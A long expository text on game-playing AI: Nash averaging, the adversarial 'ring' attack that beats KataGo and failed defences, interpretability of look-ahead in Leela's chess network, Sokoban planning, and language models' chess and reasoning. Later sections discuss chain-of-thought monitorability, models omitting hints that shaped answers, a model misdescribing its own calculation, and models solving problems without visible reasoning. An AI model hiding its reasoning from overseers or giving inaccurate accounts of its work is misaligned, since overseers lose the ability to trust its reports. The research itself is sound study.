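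However, one triple is a weak test, because ratings plus a cyclic term can fit almost any three results between three players, including results produced by luck. If every game is decisive, it takes about 100 games to clearly distinguish a 60% score from an even one. The extra coordinates are therefore most useful when each pairing plays many games, which happens in few tournaments. In TCEC's Season 10 table, with four games per pairing, the extra coordinates would mainly have fitted noise.

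### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a different way to rank players, called Nash averaging. It addresses the problem that any average over a pool of players depends on whom the organisers include.

Adding an exact copy of C to the three-engine cycle puts B in first place. B now has two opponents it beats 70–30, and A has two that beat it by the same score. If all the engines play each other equally often, B averages 57%, C and its copy 50%, and A 43%.

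Nash averaging imagines a game in which two people each secretly choose an engine, and the engines then play a match. It works as follows:

1. Convert each match result into an advantage, which is positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds, so 70–30 becomes ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.
2. Find a mixture of engines that no single engine has an average advantage over. This is a Nash equilibrium of the imaginary game. If several mixtures qualify, take the most evenly spread one.
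3. Score each engine by its average advantage against that mixture.

In the three-engine cycle, each engine makes up a third of the mixture. When the copy of C is added, it and the original split C's third. All the engines still score zero, so duplicates no longer help any engine.

Applying this method to the Season 10 table would have changed who reached the final. The mixture is half Stockfish and half Houdini, since neither lost a mini-match. They tie for first with a score of zero, and Komodo comes third because it lost to Stockfish. Stockfish's four draws with Chiron don't lower its score, because Chiron isn't in the mixture.

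This ranking depends on a single game, though it may seem fairer to Stockfish. If Komodo had drawn the game it lost to Stockfish, all three would have tied. Nash averaging also leaves out how reliably an engine beats weaker ones, which is useful to anyone who expects to face varied opponents. Every ranking method involves choosing which opponents should count. A league weights them all equally, while Nash averaging counts only the hardest.

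### Where cycles occur

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where everyone plays badly in ways that anyone can beat, and at the upper end, where players approach perfect play. It is widest in the middle, where there are many ways to be fairly good, each with its own weaknesses.

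The researchers tested this on games including Go, Hex, noughts and crosses, and the video game StarCraft. For the board games, they created players of different strengths by varying the depth of an alpha-beta search or the number of rounds in a Monte Carlo tree search.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion human games from Lichess and another chess server, because artificial players might not behave like people. They built tables of results by rating and measured non-transitivity in two ways. They counted groups of three that formed a cycle, and they used Nash equilibria to divide the players into layers, with larger layers indicating more non-transitivity.

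Both measures peaked in the middle of the rating scale, between 1300 and 1700, where ratings were also most common, and fell towards each end. Sanjaya and colleagues infer that cycles make it harder for players to improve beyond that range. Their data fit this idea but don't establish it. Most people would probably have middling ratings anyway, if only because they don't study much.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It also reports cycles between snapshots of a program saved at different points in its self-play training. Such cycles are a practical problem for methods like AlphaZero's, in which the program learns by playing its latest version. A new version can learn to beat the last one while forgetting how to beat an older one.

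If the spinning-top picture is right, cycles should be rare among top chess engines, and the TCEC tables are consistent with that. But the players in all these studies were trying to play well in general. A program trained only to beat one opponent can produce a cycle at any level.

### The program that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which is far stronger than any human. The attacker played millions of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded for winning. Its search used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

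The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing, which can end the game, while the board still held stones that a human would consider dead but the computer rules counted as alive. Many Go players thought this was a technicality. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that prevented such passes and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing stones.

The new attack usually goes like this:

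1. The attacker builds a small living group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, while playing elsewhere in between.
3. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and doesn't defend it until it is too late. The attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player, so the results form an extreme cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker's 97% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 Elo points, so a rating based on those games would have made it the best Go player in the world.

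### How much search helped KataGo

The attack worked at every search budget the researchers tried, though more search did make KataGo harder to beat:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None, network only | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | over 97% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

KataGo was already superhuman with 4,096 visits. With about 2,400 times as much search, it still lost most of its games to a program that amateurs could beat.

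Search makes KataGo much stronger against ordinary opponents, but it fails here, probably because it depends on the network that has the blind spot. The policy network gives little probability to the moves that would save the ring, so the search rarely visits them. When the search does reach positions where the ring is in danger, the value network still evaluates them as good for KataGo. The search can correct this only by following the fight until the capture is close, which may be dozens of moves away. Galperin had noticed a similar limit to rollouts in backgammon.

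Other strong Go programs had the same flaw, and the attacker won some games against them without having trained against them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public Go server, without a computer's help during play.

Ordinary matches were very unlikely to reveal this weakness. KataGo had played a vast number of games against itself and a great many against people, but a ring of this kind seldom forms unless a player is aiming for it. KataGo's rating accurately summarized those games but did not measure its vulnerability to the attack.

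### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers began adding positions from these attacks to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested that defence and two others. In each case, they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the ring attack | 91% |
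| Repeated rounds of training a new attacker, then training KataGo against it | 81% |
| A program built on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

The first two defences protected KataGo well against the attackers it had trained on, but failed against new ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring attack. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured.

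The third defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network, but it had the same weakness. The change tested whether the network's design was the cause, since a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points and might have trouble following a group all the way around a ring. Self-play training is a more likely cause, because both programs learned from games in which rings rarely mattered.

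Another possible defence is to train against a varied population of opponents. Li and colleagues trained their xiangqi program, JiangJun, against a mixture of its earlier versions, weighted according to their Nash equilibrium, rather than always against the latest one. They then trained one attacker against JiangJun and another against a standard AlphaZero-style program. The first attacker won 8.4% of its games and the second won 25.5%.

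This suggests that a varied population helps, but the 8.4% is only a minimum for how often an attacker could win. Li and colleagues could measure only the attacks their own training found, and a longer or better search might find others. The defended versions of KataGo had also looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against them.

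## Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that plays without search might still look ahead within a single pass. When Leela's network solves a five-move checkmate this way, it must either recognise a pattern or somehow use information about the later moves. Puzzle scores can't show which it does, so researchers have examined the numbers inside the network.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. The network keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square's list to another's. Finally, the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers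 guessed that the network would also store information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

In one of the paper's puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight sacrifice on g6, which gives check. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. If the network uses look-ahead here, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

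Many puzzles are easy to solve without any look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues filtered a set of 900,000 from Lichess:

1. They removed puzzles in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. Simple pattern recognition could probably solve these.
2. They removed puzzles in which the full network gave any of those moves less than 50%. When the network gets a puzzle wrong, nobody knows which line to look for inside it.
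3. They removed puzzles in which the tiny network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, so that there was one clear follow-up move to look for.

Filtering left only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent was capturing a sacrificed piece. The results below were weaker in the other 17%.

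### Replacing the numbers on one square

The main experiment used activation patching, which tests whether a network needs the information in a particular place:

1. The researchers make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that spoils the winning move. They choose a change that has a large effect on the full network's output and hardly any on the tiny network's.
2. They run the full network on the changed position and save its internal numbers.
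3. They run it on the original position, but after one layer they replace the numbers for one square with the saved ones.
4. They measure how far the winning move's log odds fall. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).

Replacing the numbers on the follow-up move's landing square (h4 in the example) after layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

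As a baseline, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle. These maximum effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because they chose the square after measuring all 61 effects.

The baseline leaves out the changed square and the first move's landing square because the network's design explains their large effects. The two positions differ only on the changed square when they enter the network, and the network calculates the first move's score partly from its landing square. In the example, the largest effect was on h6 (the changed square) in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers.

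### How information about the follow-up reaches the first move

One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information from h4 back to g6. For every pair of squares, each head calculates a number that sets how much information passes from one to the other. That makes 4,096 numbers per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network.

Jenner and colleagues set one of these numbers to zero, the one connecting the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the winning move's log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. In puzzles where the first move and the reply landed on different squares, setting those other numbers to zero had the larger effect, so the head may have another function there.

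Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the follow-up move. The researchers identified 78 heads that mainly connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. They then blocked the information leaving the follow-up square through the heads for the piece that moves there. In the example, this means stopping the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to d4, where the rook started. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

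The researchers also trained a probe to predict, from the network's activations and the first move, the square where the follow-up move would land. Using activations after layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15% when trained on a network with random weights, so at least some of the accuracy came from what Leela's network had learned.

But a probe can detect information that a network never uses. Jenner told Filan in an AXRP podcast interview, *38.3* (2024), that removing what the probe had found often made the network play worse, but so did similar random changes. The patching and attention experiments are better evidence, because the damage depended on which square the researchers interfered with. Jenner added that the effects were large where they occurred, but that some of the filtered puzzles showed none.

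### One line or several

These experiments follow a single line of play. In a LessWrong post that shares the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner distinguishes looking ahead along one line from search, which would involve comparing several. A network could examine one promising line and, if that line fails, choose a safe-looking move by rule of thumb. Jenner would call that look-ahead but not necessarily search.

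Some evidence suggests that the network considers alternatives. Jenner described to Filan an informal test on a few positions in which either of two moves started a winning attack. When the researchers interfered with one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell. They never repeated the test on a large set of puzzles because such positions are hard to find automatically.

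Diogo Cruz extended the study in a 2025 paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz found evidence that the network uses information about moves up to seven ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and that it considers alternative lines as well as the main one. Both behaviors depended heavily on the position.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues used a different method on BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained a simplified copy of each part of the network to break that part's calculations into "features", such as "an enemy knight is on this square". Each layer has tens of thousands of possible features, but only a few dozen are active on any one square. They then switched features off one at a time to find which ones affected a given move, and called the result that move's pathway.

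The pathways for the network's top two moves were largely separate. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most important features for each move and found an average overlap of 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. Random sets of features would share fewer than one. When the network rated one move much higher than the other, the overlap was 1.63%. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67% on average, but features in the other move's pathway by 2%.

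The network therefore evaluates candidate moves in parallel, with fairly little shared calculation. This doesn't show that it calculates a line of future moves for each candidate, since the separate features for each move could all describe the current position. Some of the separation comes from the network's design, which scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on.

Lin and colleagues found look-ahead in the g6 puzzle, using a different network and method from Jenner's. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features carried that information to g6.

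### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that all this evidence also fits a network that recognises patterns several moves long. In training, the network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so interfering with that square would harm its play.

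The difference would appear in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had included a piece blocking this checkmate. A program that plays out the moves would still find the block, but a network that had only learned patterns would miss it.

Jenner replied that there is no clear boundary between the two. A network might learn about blocking only for rook checkmates on h4, for those anywhere on the h-file, for all rook checkmates, or for any attack along a line. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle of this range, and thought the attention heads were evidence against very narrow patterns because they work in many different positions. The commenter answered that general parts don't by themselves make a general method. A network may be able to calculate that a bishop can reach h6 but still not use that fact in a combination that is new to it.

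The commenter also proposed testing this by training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leaving one type of combination out of the checkmate examples. If the network works out positions by playing through its own moves, it should still predict checkmates of that type. Jenner expected it to succeed with narrow types of combination either way, because the two outputs would share most of the network. The experiment therefore might not settle the argument.

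The experiments by Jenner and colleagues show that, in some tactical positions, information about a specific later move affects which move the network plays first. The commenter is right that this doesn't demonstrate a general search algorithm, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does. Another chess transformer played much worse in Chess960, which also suggests that such networks depend on familiar positions much more than a search does.

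### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they have since revised, tested what the same network would play if it stopped early. They switched off all the layers after a certain point and used the network's normal output step to turn the unfinished numbers into move probabilities. A tournament between the resulting players gave these ratings:

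| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| none | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| all 15 | 2268 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the gain. The sharp rise starts with layer 12, which contains the head that carries information from the follow-up move to the first move. The ratings for early layers may understate what the network has calculated by that point, because the output step is built to use numbers from the final layer.

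In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving checkmate with a rook on h6. The network favors queen moves before the first layer and captures in the early layers. After layers 9 and 10, its top-ranked move is a queen check that loses the queen. After layer 12, it assigns a 52% probability to the rook move to h6, which works only after the sacrifice. The probability of the knight sacrifice rises to 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

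In many other puzzles, some earlier layer of the network favors the winning move but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues applied Jenner's filters and found 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. Another 23,601 puzzles passed the same filters and ended with the right move. Forgotten puzzles also occur with other Leela networks.

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning move. In 63.4%, the network ranks the winning move first until the last step of the last layer.

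A layer could sometimes find the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. A probe found the follow-up square in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. The researchers also cut the one connection from the follow-up square to the first move's square in puzzles where patching had already shown look-ahead and the right move ranked first just before the last layer. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead may be necessary more often than that, since the information can also travel by other routes.

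### What the value network adds

Leela's value output prefers the position after the winning move to the position after the move the network actually chose in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. It would be easy to conclude that the network had known the answer all along. But an appendix to the paper explains that this comparison uses the network on two later positions, which makes it a one-ply search. At the puzzle position itself, the value output doesn't detect the win:

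| Puzzles | Average chance of winning before the solution move | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

The policy and value outputs therefore agree on the forgotten puzzles, and both are wrong until someone plays the winning move. The 63.0% for solved puzzles is low, given that nearly all of those positions are winning. A player who had calculated the whole combination would be more confident, so the look-ahead is probably incomplete even when the network finds the right move.

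### Steering the network away from safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, which protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Such moves are usually sensible in ordinary games, but they can be wrong when a sacrifice wins. The researchers tested this with the hand-written evaluation from Stockfish 8, which has separate terms for king safety and threats. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change each term, and found that the late layers put more weight on safety and less on attack.

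The researchers then changed the network's activations after layer 13 to reduce how much the opponent's threats affected its play. They applied the same change at every square, and it was about half as large as the activations. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share the network solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes helped much less, so the direction of the change mattered.

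This supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides some solutions, but with the same change the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the improvement must therefore come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and checks.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues found a similar bias in a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The failure is unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6% of a sample of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

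The researchers found that the network underrated the mating move partly because of White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. The move's probability rose to 91.7% when they removed the pawn, and to 90.6% when they left it there but switched off the feature that detects it. They suggest that the pawn made White's queen and king look well defended, which made the network less likely to attack.

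The researchers could also make the network worse. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends. When they copied it onto h7, as if Black's rook were protecting the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network had evidently been relying on the rook not defending that square.

### What happens when search returns

A search would have found that checkmate as soon as it tried the move, because the rules alone settle the result. Most forgotten puzzles take longer, and an appendix by Sandmann and colleagues measures how much search Leela needs to find the first move of the solution. They compared the normal network with a version that takes its move probabilities from just before the last layer:

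| Nodes searched | Normal network | Without the last layer's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle. Eight nodes recover more than half of the solutions, and 2,048 recover nearly all of them. The last layer makes the search use more nodes in these puzzles, but it helps in the puzzles the network normally solves, where the version without the last layer's changes found only 76.7% of the solutions with one node.

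Search recovers most of Leela's forgotten solutions within about a hundred visits, but KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after millions. The value network probably explains the difference. Leela's value network evaluates the position correctly once the winning move has been played, so the search only has to try that move. KataGo's value network was still wrong many moves later. In the few puzzles that Leela's search missed, the value network usually rated the position after the solution as losing, which fits this explanation.

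Leela's training method would have taught the network to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training. When the researchers ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training examples, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of the visits. The positions probably never came up, and the errors arose because a preference that works in most games carried over to positions where it doesn't.

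### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have found clearer evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are recurrent, meaning they run the same layers repeatedly and carry their internal values over from one move to the next. They learned by trial and error, without a search program.

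Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, trained probes to predict where the player would go and which way it would push each box. The probes could detect a plan before the network carried it out, and the plan improved when the network had extra time to process the level. When the researchers changed the network's internal numbers to represent a different route, its behaviour also changed. The network's method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

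Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network and found that it sometimes walks in circles before starting a difficult level, which gives it more processing steps. In *Path channels and plan extension kernels* (2026), they traced how it stores and builds its plans. Certain groups of numbers record the direction it will push a box from each square. Other parts of the network extend the path one step at a time and shorten it when the path hits an obstacle, so another route can replace it.

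These findings go further than those in chess. The Sokoban researchers could describe much of the planning method and change a plan in a chosen direction. Jenner told Filan that the Leela team had no result in which they used a probe to make the network choose a specific different move. Sokoban is easier to study because it has no opponent, so a plan is just a route. A recurrent network can also keep working on its plan from move to move, while Leela runs each of its 15 layers once and starts over in the next position.

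### How much the researchers had to know beforehand

These methods can show that a network uses information about a particular later move, and can locate some of the parts that carry it, but only if the observer knows which move to look for. Jenner and colleagues took the correct line from the puzzle database and tested only positions that the network solved. They also knew the rules of chess, used a weaker network to filter out easy positions, and studied a network design that stores information by square.

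In a reply under the LessWrong post, Jenner gave several reasons to doubt that the method would transfer easily to systems that plan in the real world. Chess probably favours look-ahead more than many other tasks. Its positions and moves are simple and exactly defined, and researchers can usually use a stronger engine to find the right reason for a move. For a system acting in the world, there might be no example where anyone knows for certain why it acted as it did. Jenner's impression was that even in chess, the mechanisms were "much less prevalent in random states" than in the selected puzzles.

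Lin and colleagues' method needs less advance knowledge because it extracts features without anyone specifying them first, but people still have to work out what the features mean. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of position. Features from two types of component averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. Many features remained hard to interpret, and language models couldn't yet label them reliably. The simplified copies also only approximate the network's calculations, so a pathway may leave out something that affected the move.

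None of these methods identifies what a network is aiming for. Jenner said, for example, that the results so far couldn't have shown whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other goal that usually leads to winning.

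## Language models that plan in text or without it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token comes from one pass through the network. A model that answers immediately therefore relies on learned intuition, much like a chess network without search. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out their reasoning first. These models make thousands of passes before answering, and people can read the text they produce along the way.

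### The Kaggle chess tournament

In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, held a chess knockout for eight general-purpose language models. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes matches of up to four games. The models received the position as text and replied with a move, without any tools. A model that gave an illegal move had three more tries before it lost the game.

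All four quarter-finals ended 4–0, as Pinhata (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, which lost every game within eight moves because it couldn't find a legal move. o3 then beat o4-mini in the semi-final and xAI's Grok 4 in the final, both 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

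Four games are too few to rank two players, so Kaggle also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models. Chessdom reports the resulting ratings, estimated on a human scale, as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. The 291-point gap gives o3 an expected score of 84%. If there were no draws, o3 would win four games in a row about half the time, so the one-sided final was unsurprising.

A rating of 1686 is typical of a decent club player. DeepMind's searchless chess network, with only 270 million parameters, reached 2299, although on a different rating scale. The chess column in The Spectator noted that nearly all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, and that the openings usually made sense and the serious errors came later. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, quoted in the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*, said that Grok "made so many mistakes" in the final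 and o3 did not. Chess openings fill many books and websites, so a model can know them well and still play badly in a position nobody has written about.

Google has since added games with hidden information. Its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) introduced a poker tournament, in which models must infer opponents' cards and adapt to their style of play.

### Search around the model and search in text

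A programmer can put a language model inside an ordinary search, or train the model to write the search out itself. Schultz and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They first trained a language model on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, the model could list promising moves with an estimated value for each. It could also write down the position that followed from a move, so it needed no game engine to apply the rules.

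In an approach called external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search. Whenever the search reaches a new position, the model writes out the position, the promising moves and their values.

In internal search, the model searches without a separate program. Schultz and colleagues converted search trees into text and trained the model to write such a tree and then choose a move. This is related to amortised planning, but the model learns to reproduce the search steps as well as the result.

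Search made the model substantially stronger. In chess it reached grandmaster level, and the number of positions it examined per move was closer to a human's than to an engine's.

A fair comparison between external search and a written tree requires equal token budgets. Suppose the model needs 100 tokens to describe and evaluate a position (the number is invented). An external search of 100 positions then takes 10,000 tokens, while a written tree with four moves and three replies to each contains 16 positions and takes 1,600. If the external search did better, its larger budget could be the whole reason, since with 1,600 tokens it too could evaluate only 16 positions.

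Even with equal budgets, external search has an advantage because ordinary code stores the tree and calculates the averages without mistakes. A model writing its own tree has to track everything in its text, and an error about where a piece stands affects every line that follows. Still, a small tree can improve play a lot. In Braun's experiments with a small chess network, the first 100 rounds of search added nearly 800 Elo points.

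Queen, a chess model that Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released in October 2026, also writes about its moves, but its strength has a different source. It contains a network taken from Leela Chess Zero, which examines the position. A small language model reads that network's internal numbers, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports these ratings:

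| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network on its own | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Queen without Leela's network | 514 |

Without Leela's network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. The test was harsh because the developers had trained the model to depend on the network, and a language model trained to play from text alone could do much better. Still, the ratings leave little doubt that Queen's judgement comes from the network. Someone who read only Queen's explanations could easily mistake them for the process that produced the moves.

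### Whether written reasoning is search

A reasoning model working on a chess position may try a move, follow the likely reply, decide that the line fails, and go back to try another. This is explicit search, but it lacks the guarantees of a tree algorithm.

Suppose a player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 6 and −4 to the player, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 2 and 3. Alpha-beta search has to check both replies to A before it can prefer that move, so it finds the −4 and plays B. A language model might write that A leads to a position worth 6 and B to one worth 3 at most, so A is better. The model has compared the two moves, but nothing forced it to look for the opponent's best reply.

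This freedom can also save a lot of work, because a model that evaluates lines well can drop a bad one after a few words, as Shannon wanted his type B programs to do. The model can also switch methods halfway through a problem, which alpha-beta search never does.

Writing clearly improves results on hard problems. Anthropic published scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with and without "extended thinking", a mode in which the model could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer:

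| Test | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 23.3% | 61.3% |
| MATH 500, mathematics problems | 82.2% | 96.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 68.0% | 78.2% |

The gain was largest on the competition problems, which take the most steps. These figures probably understate how much writing out steps helps, because the model could still show some working in its answer when extended thinking was off. The AIME score rose further, to 80.0%, when the model produced many solutions and a second model, trained to score them, picked one. That setup is closer to a game engine because one network proposes options and another evaluates them.

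Writing helps partly because a standard language model has a fixed number of layers and goes through them once per pass. A calculation with more steps than the layers can perform has to continue in a later pass, and a written token is the main way to carry a finished result back to the first layer. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives overseers an opportunity, since they can read what a model needs to write to solve a hard problem, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

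A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. The models could answer these questions without writing much, so the result doesn't show that written reasoning is equally incomplete on problems where the model depends on it.

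The scores in Stockfish's search tree determine its move. A language model's written reasoning may not affect its answer, so researchers have to test whether it did.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models can also plan ahead without writing the plan down. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit".

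A model that produces one token at a time could write most of the second line and only then look for a rhyme. The researchers tested this as follows:

1. They trained a simplified copy of the network's calculations, made up of features, much as Lin and colleagues later did with Leela.
2. They looked at which features were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were among them.
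3. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point. The model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".
4. They added a feature for "green" instead. The model wrote a line that ended in "green", even though it no longer rhymed.

The whole line changed to lead up to the new word, so the feature had affected the words in between as well as the last one. The researchers changed the plan and got a different line, which is stronger evidence than detecting a future word with a probe. Jenner and colleagues had no comparable result for Leela.

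The plan was simple, though, because it covered only one line of verse and the rhyme left few good options. Two candidate words were active at once, which suggests that the model considered alternatives, but there was no sign that it worked through the consequences of each, as a search would. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from those successes.

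In the same study, a model's explanation of a sum didn't match how it had calculated it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people's explanations of addition, not from its own calculation.

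### Harder problems without writing

By December 2026, models could solve much harder problems without written reasoning than they could a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by estimating how long each would take a strong competition student.

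*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing out a solution. Earlier models had solved problems of about six minutes at most. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model answers far faster.

Other tests point the same way but show how uneven the ability is. These are the shares of problems that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.5 solved without written reasoning:

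| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The chess result is a large improvement in learned intuition for a model not designed for chess. Performance on Sudoku and KenKen improved much less. These puzzles usually require filling in many squares that constrain one another, so a wrong guess can spoil every later entry, and it helps to be able to write down a number and cross it out again.

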